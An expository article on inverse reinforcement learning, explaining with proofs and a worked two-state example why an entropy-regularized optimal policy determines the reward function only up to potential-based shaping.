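# Recovering a reward function up to potential shaping from an entropy-regularized optimal policy

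## What is an entropy-regularized optimal policy, and what does it mean to infer a reward from one?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and wants the utility function behind their choices, and an engineer who watches expert drivers and wants a reward that will train a machine to drive as they do.

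Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so an observer may not be able to recover the original reward. How much she can recover depends on how she assumes the agent chooses. The answer is unusually simple if she assumes that the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

### From a reward to a policy

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states s, a finite set of actions a, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), called the *dynamics*, which give the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends on nothing earlier than the current state and action. A reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35%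 as much as an immediate one.

A policy π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The classical aim is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted reward,

E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ].

At least one policy that maximizes this sum is deterministic, meaning it picks a single action in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the chosen action also does not vary smoothly with the reward. If the reward of the second-best action rises gradually, the agent keeps choosing the same action until, at some point, it switches completely to the other.

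Entropy regularization changes the aim. The entropy of a probability distribution measures how spread out it is, and for the policy in state s it equals

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

with natural logarithms throughout. This is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and log 2 ≈ 0.69 when it tosses a fair coin between two. An entropy-regularized agent collects r(s,a) + λH(π(·|s)) at each step and maximizes the discounted sum of that. The weight λ > 0 is the *temperature*, and the policy that attains the maximum is the *soft-optimal* policy, another name for the entropy-regularized optimal policy.

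Designers of learning algorithms add the entropy bonus partly to keep the algorithm exploring. In IRL, the bonus instead models an imperfect demonstrator. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that it lets the observer treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Any recorded sequence of actions then has positive probability under the model. Without the bonus, one mistake by an otherwise good driver could rule out every reward except trivial ones.

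### The soft Bellman equation

To find the soft-optimal policy, let V(s) be the largest discounted sum of reward and entropy bonus that the agent can attain from state s. This is the soft value. The soft action value Q(s,a) is the corresponding total once the agent has taken action a, leaving out the entropy of that first choice. Write PV(s,a) for the expected value of V at the next state, the sum over s′ of P(s′|s,a)V(s′). Then

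Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γPV(s,a).

V includes every later entropy bonus, so the agent has a reason to steer towards states where it will have room to randomize. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with Boltzmann exploration, a simpler scheme that spreads out the agent's actions at the current step but ignores entropy in future states.

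Given Q, the choice in each state is a small optimization problem of its own. The agent picks probabilities q(a) that sum to 1 and maximize

Σₐ q(a)Q(s,a) − λ Σₐ q(a) log q(a).

Attach a multiplier η to the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to q(a) to zero: Q(s,a) − λ log q(a) − λ − η = 0. The terms λ and η are the same for every action, so q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Dividing by the total gives the softmax rule

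π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ).

Putting these probabilities back into the objective gives the maximum itself, which is the value of the state:

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

The equation for Q and the equation for V together make up the *soft Bellman equation*. The expression on the right is a smoothed maximum. It lies somewhere between the largest Q(s,a) and that number plus λ times the log of the number of actions, and it closes in on the ordinary maximum as λ goes to zero. With its help the softmax rule takes the compact form

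π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

An exponential is never zero, so the policy gives every action positive probability in every state, however poor the action. This is because the slope of the entropy function becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so moving a small enough amount of probability to an unused action always increases the entropy term by more than it reduces the expected reward.

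The solution is also unique. If Δ is the largest difference between two candidate functions Q₁ and Q₂ over all states and actions, their smoothed maxima differ by at most Δ in any state, since adding Δ to every entry raises the smoothed maximum by exactly Δ. Averaging over next states cannot widen this gap, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so one pass through the soft Bellman equation leaves the two functions at most γΔ apart. If both already solved the equation, the pass would leave them unchanged, so Δ ≤ γΔ, which forces Δ = 0 when γ < 1. Kang gives this as a short lemma, and the same contraction guarantees that a solution exists and that repeated passes from any starting point converge to it.

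The other step is that the small optimization problem has exactly one maximizer for a given Q, because entropy is strictly concave. Each reward therefore determines one Q, which determines one policy. An ordinary MDP can have many optimal policies. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove that exactly one policy is optimal at any positive temperature, and their result extends well beyond finite state spaces. Their version penalizes distance from a fixed reference policy. When that reference is uniform over finitely many actions, subtracting the penalty is the same as adding the entropy bonus, up to a constant.

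### Two states, solved forwards

Consider an environment with two states, A and B, and two deterministic actions. "Stay" keeps the agent in its current state, and "move" takes it to the other. The reward is 0 in A and (ln 4)/0.9 ≈ 1.54 in B, whichever action the agent takes, with the value in B chosen to give a round answer. The example uses γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

From either state the agent can reach either state next, so the smoothed maximum over future values is the same in both:

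V(A) = log( exp(0.9 V(A)) + exp(0.9 V(B)) ),

V(B) = 1.54 + log( exp(0.9 V(A)) + exp(0.9 V(B)) ).

Subtracting the two equations gives V(B) − V(A) = 1.54. Ending up in B is therefore worth 0.9 × 1.54 ≈ ln 4 more than ending up in A. Under the softmax rule, this gap gives odds of 4 to 1, so the agent chooses B with probability 0.8 from either state. The first equation then reduces to V(A) = 0.9 V(A) + ln 5, so V(A) = 10 ln 5 ≈ 16.09 and V(B) ≈ 17.63.

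| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q | Q − V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 14.48 | −1.61 | 0.2 |
| A | move | B | 0 | 15.87 | −0.22 | 0.8 |
| B | stay | B | 1.54 | 17.41 | −0.22 | 0.8 |
| B | move | A | 1.54 | 16.03 | −1.61 | 0.2 |

The value of 16.09 in state A is the sum of about 11.09 in discounted reward and 5.00 in entropy bonus, which accrues at 0.50 per step over an effective horizon of ten steps. An ordinary optimal agent starting in A would go to B at once and stay there, receiving a discounted reward of 13.86. The entropy-regularized agent gives up 2.77 of that reward to gain the 5.00 bonus.

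The probability of heading for B depends on the temperature λ. It falls to 0.67 at λ = 2, rises to 0.94 at λ = 0.5, and approaches 1 as λ approaches 0, as in the ordinary optimal policy. The example also needs discounting, because with γ = 1 the first equation would become V(A) = V(A) + 1.73, which no finite V(A) satisfies.

The equations can also be solved by repeated passes, starting from a guess of zero for both values. After one pass the values are 0.69 and 2.23, far from the exact 16.09 and 17.63, but the gap between them is already the correct 1.54, and a softmax choice based on them already has the right probabilities. The values themselves converge much more slowly, and V(A) has reached only 16.01 after fifty passes. The policy depends only on the differences in value between actions in the same state, so the values can change a great deal without changing the policy. For example,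 adding 1 to every reward raises both values by 10 and leaves all four probabilities unchanged.

### The same problem backwards

Suppose an observer has the last column of the table but not the fourth. She knows the policy, the dynamics P, the discount factor γ and the temperature λ, and she knows that the agent maximizes reward plus entropy. The inverse problem, as Cao and colleagues pose it, is to find all reward functions r for which this policy is soft-optimal. Knowing λ fixes the scale of the reward, since doubling both λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

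This version of the problem deliberately assumes a lot of knowledge. Econometricians separate *identification*, what an observer could learn from unlimited data, from *estimation*, what she can learn from the data she has. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) puts identification logically before estimation. If two values of an unknown quantity imply the same distribution of observable data, no estimator can distinguish them, however large the sample. Data from a given environment therefore can't distinguish two rewards that have the same soft-optimal policy there, because the policy and the dynamics determine the probability of everything an observer could see the agent do.

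By comparison, estimating the policy itself is tractable, because an observer can count how often the agent takes each action in each state. Cao and colleagues note that these frequencies converge to the true probabilities as the record grows, provided that the agent can get from every state to every other. This works because every action has positive probability. An agent that never tried an action would leave no evidence about it. In the two-state environment, 1,000 steps contain about 200 visits to A and 800 to B. The observer's estimate of the log odds then has a standard error of about 0.18 in A, where the true value is 1.39, and about 0.09 in B.

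Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this route in general. They estimate the policy by penalized maximum likelihood, reconstruct a reward from the estimate, and bound the error in the reward that comes from error in the estimated policy. More data shrinks that error, but multiple rewards fit even the true policy equally well, so they must use an extra criterion to select one as the target.

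A policy can also determine a reward gap that is hard to estimate from observed choices. At a temperature of λ = 0.1 in the same example, the odds in favour of B become 4¹⁰ to 1, or roughly a million to one. The policy still determines the gap of ln 4 exactly, but an observer would wait about a million steps to see the agent choose the other option once.

At λ = 0, where the agent is an ordinary optimizer, even perfect data contains much less information about the reward. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls the general problem, that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal, degeneracy. With entropy regularization, a constant reward is no longer consistent with every policy. In the two-state environment, it would make the soft-optimal agent choose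 "stay" and "move" with probability one half each, so an observer who sees a probability of 0.8 can reject it.

We can also infer the size of the reward from an entropy-regularized policy. Suppose we know that the reward is 0 in A and an unknown number x in B. An ordinary optimizer has the same policy for every positive x, whether x is 0.01 or 1,000. The entropy-regularized agent heads for B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9x)), which is different for each x, so a probability of 0.8 implies that x is about 1.54.

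That last inference relied on the restriction that the reward is 0 in A and does not depend on the action. Without it, the observer knows only that the two action values differ by ln 4. Each action value is the sum of an immediate reward and a discounted future value, and she cannot tell how much of the difference comes from each. A higher reward for moving to B could explain it just as well as a higher reward for being in B.

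Cao and colleagues prove that the soft-optimal policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature together determine the reward exactly up to potential shaping. One number h(s) remains free for each state, and choosing it changes the reward from r(s,a) to r(s,a) + h(s) − γPh(s,a), where Ph(s,a) is the expected value of h at the next state.

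## Why does potential shaping leave the policy unchanged?

Potential shaping moves reward between being in a state and getting there, and the value of the future changes by an amount that exactly offsets the change in the reward for getting there. In the two-state environment, the reward was 0 in A and 1.54 in B, whichever action the agent took. With the potential h(A) = 0 and h(B) = −1.54, the shaped reward r + h − γPh is 0 for any action that leads to A and 0.9 × 1.54 ≈ 1.39 for any action that leads to B, so the agent is now rewarded for heading to B instead of for being there.

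| State | Action | Next state | Original reward | Shaped reward | Shaped Q | Shaped V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 0 | 14.48 | 16.09 | 0.2 |
| A | move | B | 0 | 1.39 | 15.87 | 16.09 | 0.8 |
| B | stay | B | 1.54 | 1.39 | 15.87 | 16.09 | 0.8 |
| B | move | A | 1.54 | 0 | 14.48 | 16.09 | 0.2 |

The value of state B has dropped from 17.63 to 16.09, and both of its action values have dropped by the same 1.54. The values in state A are unchanged. Since the differences between action values within each state are the same as before, so are the action probabilities.

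### The proof from the soft Bellman equation

Let r′ = r + h − γPh, for any function h of the state. We guess that the new action value is Q + h and check that it satisfies both halves of the soft Bellman equation.

The smoothed maximum of the guess is

λ log Σₐ exp((Q(s,a) + h(s))/λ) = V(s) + h(s),

because h(s) is the same for every action and comes out of the sum as a common factor. The new state value is therefore V + h. Put it into the other half of the equation, with the new reward:

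r′ + γP(V + h) = r + h − γPh + γPV + γPh = Q + h.

When we substitute Q + h and V + h into the soft Bellman equation for r′, the −γPh in the reward cancels the γPh in the future value, so this pair solves the equation. The equation has only one solution when γ < 1, so these are the soft values of the shaped problem. The policy depends only on Q − V, which is unchanged because (Q + h) − (V + h) = Q − V.

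The only property of the smoothed maximum that the argument uses is that adding a number to every entry raises the result by that number. The ordinary maximum has this property too, so the same steps work with "max" in place of the smoothed maximum. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, go through the ordinary case line by line.

### The sum along a trajectory

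The invariance also follows from adding up rewards, without any Bellman equation. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. On each transition, let the shaping term pay h(s) − γh(s′), where s′ is the state the agent actually reaches. The discounted total over N steps is

[h(s₀) − γh(s₁)] + γ[h(s₁) − γh(s₂)] + γ²[h(s₂) − γh(s₃)] + … = h(s₀) − γᴺh(s_N).

In the discounted sum over N steps, the −γh(s₁) from the first step cancels the +γh(s₁) from the second, and so on, leaving h(s₀) − γᴺh(s_N). The last term vanishes as N grows because h is bounded and γ < 1. Shaping therefore adds h(s₀) to the total whatever the agent does, since the agent doesn't control where it starts. The entropy bonus depends only on the policy, so shaping doesn't change it.

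In the example, an agent that starts in B and stays there collects 15.40 under the original reward and 13.86 under the shaped one. An agent that leaves B at once and stays in A collects 1.54 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one. Shaping lowers both totals by 1.54.

Shaping shifts every policy's value from a given start state by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies. A policy within ε of the optimum for the shaped reward is therefore also within ε of the optimum for the original reward.

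It also means that no policy can raise its shaped return by going round in circles, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Other bonuses don't guarantee this. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

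Klassen's simplified version has a row of states with no discounting, a reward of −1 per step and a reward of 100 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. If each step right earns a bonus of 3, then a step right followed by a step left earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this for ever. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row give the same bonus for a step right but −3 for a step left, so the loop earns −2, as it did without a bonus. In the undiscounted case, the shaping terms must sum to zero around every cycle (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

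### What Ng, Harada and Russell proved

Problems like the cyclist's led Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) to ask, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which extra rewards a designer can add to speed up learning without changing what the agent ends up learning. Their shaping term is F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the term above with Φ = −h. They proved that adding it to the reward of any MDP, with any potential Φ, does not change the set of optimal policies. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

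Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates in full. If F does not have the potential form, there exist transition probabilities and a reward for which no optimal policy of the modified problem is optimal in the original one. The same F may still be harmless in many other MDPs.

For example, let F add a bonus of 1 for any action that leads to B. No potential produces this bonus. If the reward is 0 in A and 1.54 in B, an ordinary optimizer goes to B with or without the bonus. But if the reward is 0.5 in A and 0 in B, the optimizer should stay in A, and the bonus makes it go to B instead, where it receives 1 per step.

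A general construction is nearly as short. Suppose F depends only on the two states, and pick a state z with F(z,z) = 0, which subtracting a constant from F can always arrange. Try the potential Φ(s) = −F(s,z). If it fails to reproduce F, then for some s₁ and s₂ the gap

Δ = F(s₁,s₂) + γF(s₂,z) − F(s₁,z)

is not zero. This gap is the bonus for travelling from s₁ to z by way of s₂, minus the bonus for going directly. Say Δ is positive. Build an environment in which z is a dead end and the agent in s₁ can take either route, and pay Δ/2 for the direct one. Without F the direct route is better by Δ/2, and with F the detour is better by Δ/2. (A negative Δ calls for a reward on the detour instead, and the case s₁ = z needs a small variation.) Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) likewise build their counterexample from the gap between F and a potential term.

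The construction works only if we can choose the environment freely. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the 1999 converse applies to a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics, so that every transition might be possible. The paper extends the converse to a designer who knows which transitions can happen, provided that whenever two different next states are possible from a state s, two different actions can lead to them. Even then, the guarantee must hold for every reward and every set of transition probabilities compatible with that knowledge.

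An observer doing IRL, by contrast, has one policy to explain in one environment with known dynamics. Any reward that fits the policy there is a candidate, even if it fails in other environments. For ordinary optimizers, the candidates include many more rewards than potential shaping describes, as Cao and colleagues point out when they compare their theorem with the 1999 one. The bonus for heading to B is one of them. The same bonus raises a soft-optimal agent's probability of choosing B from 0.8 to about 0.92, so the observer can rule it out. With entropy regularization, potential shaping is again the only way the candidate rewards can differ, even in a single environment, though that needs a separate proof.

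### Shaping with an entropy bonus

In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) state that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for any bounded Φ, lowers an entropy-regularized agent's optimal Q and V by Φ(s) and leaves its optimal policy unchanged. They show that Q and V shift by the same amount for every policy. In their setting, as in that of Jhaveri and colleagues, the agent is penalized for departing from a fixed prior policy instead of receiving an entropy bonus.

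Adamczyk and colleagues prove this differently. Suppose we have solved a problem with reward ρ and now want to solve one with reward r in the same environment. They show that we can instead solve a "corrective" problem, with reward r − ρ and the old optimal policy as the prior. Its optimal policy is also optimal for r, and adding its values to the old ones gives the values for r.

Suppose ρ is only a shaping term, Φ(s) − γΦ(s′). The agent gains nothing by departing from the prior, because differences between actions in immediate reward are exactly offset by differences in future value, so the old optimal policy is the prior. The corrective problem then has the same prior as the original problem and the reward r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and it has the same solution as the problem with that prior and reward r.

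*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) showed that potential-based shaping preserves the optimality of stochastic policies. It also showed that adding shaping to soft Q-learning, an algorithm for finding soft-optimal policies, does not affect the agent's ability to learn one. Adamczyk and colleagues later wrongly believed that nobody had derived shaping results for entropy-regularized learning before them.

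Shaping does change how long the solution takes to compute. Adamczyk and colleagues solved a maze with the goal in one bottom corner, then used its value function as the potential for a maze with the goal in the other bottom corner. Repeatedly applying the soft Bellman equation converged faster with the shaped reward, and the improvement grew with the size of the maze. The ideal potential is the problem's own value function, V. With Φ = V, the shaped value is zero in every state, and the shaped reward is Q − V, which equals λ log π(a|s).

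### Shaping on transitions and shaping on average

The trajectory argument used h(s) − γh(s′), which depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The Bellman proof used h(s) − γPh(s,a), its average over next states. The two are the same when each action has only one possible outcome. They differ if the floor is slippery, so that "move" in state A succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in A. With the potential from the table, the transition version adds 1.39 when the agent reaches B and nothing when it slips. The averaged version adds 0.8 × 1.39 ≈ 1.11 on every attempt.

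The agent chooses its action before it knows the next state, so a reward on transitions, R(s,a,s′), affects its decision only through the average over next states. The soft action value is the expectation of R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′), and replacing R by its average doesn't change that expectation. Cao and colleagues therefore write rewards as r(s,a) without loss of generality, as long as the environment stays fixed.

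A designer can write down h(s) − γh(s′) without knowing the transition probabilities P, and it is a shaping term in every environment. But the averaged form depends on P, so a term computed for one environment is generally not a shaping term after the dynamics change.

Rewards on transitions can also change in ways that leave the averaged reward, and so the policy, the same. On the slippery floor, adding 1 to the reward when "move" succeeds and subtracting 4 when it fails changes the average by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. This is not potential shaping, which would add the same amount for ending up in A after a slip as after "stay". Skalse and Farrugia-Roberts (2022) call this kind of change S′-redistribution, and they show that for rewards on transitions a soft-optimal policy leaves both it and potential shaping undetermined.

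Adamczyk and colleagues overlook this when they write that any shaping function that preserves the optimal policy must be potential-based. They make the claim about transition rewards, but it is true only of the averages. This does not conflict with the 1999 converse, which requires the guarantee to hold even when the environment changes. Once the floor is dry, the same term adds 1 to the reward for every move, and nothing offsets it.

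### Adding a constant

If h has the same value k in every state, the shaping term is k − γk = (1 − γ)k. Adding a constant c to every reward is therefore potential shaping with h = c/(1 − γ), and it raises every value by that amount. In the example, γ = 0.9 and every reward rose by 1, so both values rose by 10.

Ng and colleagues list positive linear transformations separately from shaping, since multiplying the reward by a positive constant also leaves an ordinary optimal policy unchanged. For an entropy-regularized agent, adding a constant to the reward still leaves the policy unchanged, but rescaling the reward generally does not, because a known temperature fixes its scale.

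Adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy when the task can end. An undiscounted agent that receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal will hurry. If 2 is added to every reward, it receives +1 per step and does best never to arrive. A constant potential k cannot produce this change, because its shaping term k − γk is zero when γ = 1. With discounting, an added constant can still change the policy, because an agent that finishes early misses the later bonuses. The usual convention, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* attributes to later work than the 1999 paper, is to set the potential to zero at terminal states. If h = c/(1 − γ) at all other states, shaping adds c to each ordinary step and c/(1 − γ) to the final step, the discounted sum of the bonuses the agent would have received from then on by continuing forever.

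## Why is potential shaping the only ambiguity?

Shaping by any potential leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, and no other change to the reward does. If we solve the soft Bellman equation for the reward, the only unknown in the solution is the soft value. Two rewards that fit the same policy can therefore differ only through their soft values, and a difference in soft values always enters the reward as potential shaping.

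### Solving for the reward

The softmax rule π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ) gives every action a positive probability, so the observer can take logarithms on both sides:

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Substituting Q = r + γPV and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γPV(s,a).

An observer who knows λ, π, γ and P still doesn't know V, because V depends on the reward she is trying to recover. So every reward that fits the policy has the form λ log π + v − γPv, where v is a function of the state, the soft value of that reward.

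Now suppose that two rewards r₁ and r₂ both fit, with soft values V₁ and V₂. The term λ log π is the same in both, so it drops out when we subtract:

r₂ − r₁ = h − γPh, with h = V₂ − V₁.

This is potential shaping, where the potential h is the difference between the two soft values. We already knew that shaping by h raises the soft value by h. The subtraction also shows that any two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ by potential shaping.

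### The two-state environment backwards

In the two-state environment, the observer knows that the agent heads for B with probability 0.8 from either state, that γ = 0.9 and that λ = 1. If she picks numbers v(A) and v(B), the formula gives her four rewards:

r(A, stay) = log 0.2 + v(A) − 0.9 v(A)

r(A, move) = log 0.8 + v(A) − 0.9 v(B)

r(B, stay) = log 0.8 + v(B) − 0.9 v(B)

r(B, move) = log 0.2 + v(B) − 0.9 v(A)

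The table shows the results for three choices of (v(A), v(B)).

| State | Action | Probability | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (16.09, 17.63) | Reward if v = (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| A | move | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 | −9.22 |
| B | stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.54 | 0.78 |
| B | move | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1.54 | 8.39 |

With v = 0, the reward is log π. On average, the agent loses 0.50 per step in reward and gains 0.50 per step in entropy bonus, so its value is zero in both states. Because every future is worth the same, the agent chooses based only on immediate reward. The formula for this reward contains neither P nor γ, so an observer who didn't know the dynamics or the discount factor could still write down λ log π, and it would fit the policy.

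The choice v = (16.09, 17.63) returns the true reward, but the policy alone does not determine v. The observer in the first section recovered the true reward by assuming that the reward was 0 in A and did not depend on the action, and those assumptions fix the value of v. Setting the two rewards in A equal gives 0.9 (v(B) − v(A)) = ln 4, so v(B) is 1.54 higher than v(A). Setting the reward for staying in A to zero gives 0.1 v(A) = 1.61, so v(A) = 16.09.

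With v = (0, 10), the agent still stays in B with probability 0.8, even though the reward is 8.39 for leaving B and only 0.78 for staying. This is because in A the agent receives −1.61 for each step it stays and −9.22 for going back to B. If it leaves B and returns at once, its discounted total over the two steps is 8.39 − 0.9 × 9.22 = 0.09. If it stays in B for both steps, the total is 0.78 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1.48, which is 1.39 more. Under the true reward, the two totals are 1.54 and 2.93, so the difference is also 1.39.

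We can also check the probabilities directly. With values of 0 in A and 10 in B, staying in B has an action value of 0.78 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.78, and leaving has an action value of 8.39. The gap is ln 4, so the odds of staying are 4 to 1.

### Every function of the state works

Every fitting reward must have the form given by the formula, but we haven't yet shown that every choice of v gives a fitting reward. Putting any v into the formula gives a reward, and the soft Bellman equation determines that reward's soft value. If the reward's soft value differed from v, its soft-optimal policy might also differ from π.

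It never does. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues covers any policy π that gives every action positive probability, any discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and any function v of the state. For each such combination, exactly one reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value, and it is

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γPv(s,a).

In the published version, Cao and colleagues add that the economists Magnac and Thesmar obtained a similar result in 2002, with a different source of randomness in the agent's choices.

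Since v is arbitrary, the policy is consistent with every soft value function. An observer who learned the value of every state from some other source could calculate the reward exactly.

It also follows that every policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward. Even a random number generator that chose "move" in A 80% of the time would be soft-optimal for the reward log π. So if the observer allows every reward r(s,a), she can't use the policy from a single environment to test her assumption that the agent maximizes reward plus entropy. She can test it only if she restricts the rewards or sees the agent in other environments.

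### Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's proof

Let r be the reward that the formula builds from v, and let V\* be its actual soft value. The proof has to show that V\* = v. Put r into the soft Bellman equation for V\*:

V\*(s) = λ log Σₐ exp((r(s,a) + γPV\*(s,a))/λ).

The reward contains λ log π(a|s), and the exponential turns this term into a factor π(a|s). The reward also contains v(s), which is the same for every action and comes out of the sum. What remains is

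V\*(s) = v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γP(V\* − v)(s,a)/λ).

Now define g = (V\* − v)/λ, the discrepancy between the two functions in units of the temperature. Moving v to the left, dividing by λ and taking exponentials gives

exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γPg(s,a)).

The function g = 0 solves this equation, because the probabilities sum to 1. We need to show that nothing else does.

Cao and colleagues use Jensen's inequality. For a convex function such as the exponential, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. In the state where g is smallest, the right-hand side is an average of exponentials, so it is at least the exponential of γ times an average of g. No average of g can be smaller than the minimum of g, so

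min g ≥ γ min g.

Since γ < 1, this is impossible if min g is negative. So g is at least zero everywhere.

In the state where g is largest, they apply the inequality to the average over next states inside each exponential. This shows that exp(γPg(s,a)) is at most the average of exp(γg(s′)), which is at most exp(γ max g). Hence

max g ≤ γ max g,

which is impossible if max g is positive. So g is at most zero everywhere, and therefore g = 0 and V\* = v. The softmax rule then gives the policy exp((r + γPv − v)/λ), which is π.

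The argument also works without Jensen's inequality. Pg(s,a) is an average of values of g, so it lies between the minimum and the maximum of g. Every exponential on the right-hand side therefore lies between exp(γ min g) and exp(γ max g), and so does their weighted average, which gives both inequalities.

The argument requires discounting (γ < 1). If γ = 1, any constant g would solve the equation, so the argument could not exclude a value function that differs from v by a constant.

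### A shorter proof by contraction

The first section showed by contraction that the soft Bellman equation has only one solution when γ < 1. With this fact in hand, we only need to check that the function v and the action value v + λ log π solve the equation for the reward r. Adding the discounted future value to the reward gives

r + γPv = λ log π + v − γPv + γPv = v + λ log π,

which is the proposed action value. Its smoothed maximum is

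λ log Σₐ exp((v(s) + λ log π(a|s))/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to 1. Both halves of the equation hold, so v is the soft value of r, and the softmax rule returns π.

Belomestny and colleagues use this check to prove the result for both finite and continuous state spaces. They prove the other direction with the inversion above.

The contraction also holds for bonuses other than entropy. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves it for a family of bonuses in which the agent receives λφ(π(a|s)) for taking action a, with entropy as the case φ(x) = −log x. The proof takes the policy that is best for one value function, V₁, and also uses it with another, V₂. The rewards and bonuses are the same in both cases, so the results differ only by the discounted difference in future value, which is at most γ times the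 largest gap between V₁ and V₂. The best policy for V₂ does at least as well with V₂ as this policy, and swapping V₁ and V₂ gives the bound in the other direction.

The two proofs are closely related. Applying the soft Bellman equation once replaces a discrepancy g with log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γPg(s,a)), and Cao and colleagues' equation holds for a discrepancy that this step leaves unchanged.

In the two-state environment, the discrepancy shrinks as we solve for the soft value of the reward that came from v = (0, 10) by repeated passes. The initial guess of zero in both states is right for A and 10 too low for B. After one pass the values are −1.61 and 8.39, both 1.61 too low. The error is now the same in every state, so each later pass multiplies it by exactly 0.9. After another 30 passes it is about 0.07, and the values approach 0 and 10.

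### What it costs to depart from the policy

Summing the rewards along a trajectory gives a proof that needs no fixed-point equation and shows why v doesn't affect behaviour.

Suppose that the reward is λ log π + v − γPv and that the agent follows some other policy π′. As in the previous section, the terms v − γPv cancel along the trajectory, and their expected discounted sum is v(s₀), whatever the agent does. In each state, the expected value of the remaining reward plus the entropy bonus is

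λ Σₐ π′(a|s) log π(a|s) − λ Σₐ π′(a|s) log π′(a|s) = −λD(s),

where D(s) = Σₐ π′(a|s) log(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)). This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if π′ and π agree in state s and positive otherwise. The total for the policy π′ is therefore

v(s₀) − λ E[ D(s₀) + γD(s₁) + γ²D(s₂) + … ].

The agent does best by making every D zero, which means following π, and it then receives v(s₀). This proves the theorem again.

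The function v appears only in the starting amount, which the agent can't influence. The penalty for departing from π depends on the two policies, the dynamics, γ and λ. Every reward in the class therefore has the same best policy, and every other policy is worse by the same amount under each of them.

In the two-state environment, an agent that always heads for B has D = log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 in every state, so it loses 2.23 over an effective horizon of ten steps. Under the true reward, its total from A is 16.09 − 2.23 = 13.86, which matches the discounted reward of the ordinary optimal agent in the first section. Under the reward from v = (0, 10), the same agent receives −9.22 for moving from A to B and then 0.78 per step, for a discounted total of −2.23. The value of A under that reward is 0, so the agent again loses 2.23.

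### Counting unknowns

Cao and colleagues also give a quick count that makes the size of the ambiguity plausible. Let there be |S| states and |A| actions. The reward has |S||A| unknown entries. The policy has a probability for each action in each state, but the probabilities in a state sum to 1, so it supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. The difference is

|S||A| − |S|(|A| − 1) = |S|,

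one free number per state. In the two-state environment, the reward has four entries, the policy supplies two independent probabilities, and two numbers remain free, v(A) and v(B).

A count like this is not a proof, because the policy depends non-linearly on the reward, which affects the value through a logarithm of a sum of exponentials. But if we treat both r and v as unknowns, the equations λ log π = r + γPv − v are linear. There are |S||A| equations in |S||A| + |S| unknowns. Each equation contains a reward entry that appears in no other, so the equations are independent and exactly |S| unknowns remain free.

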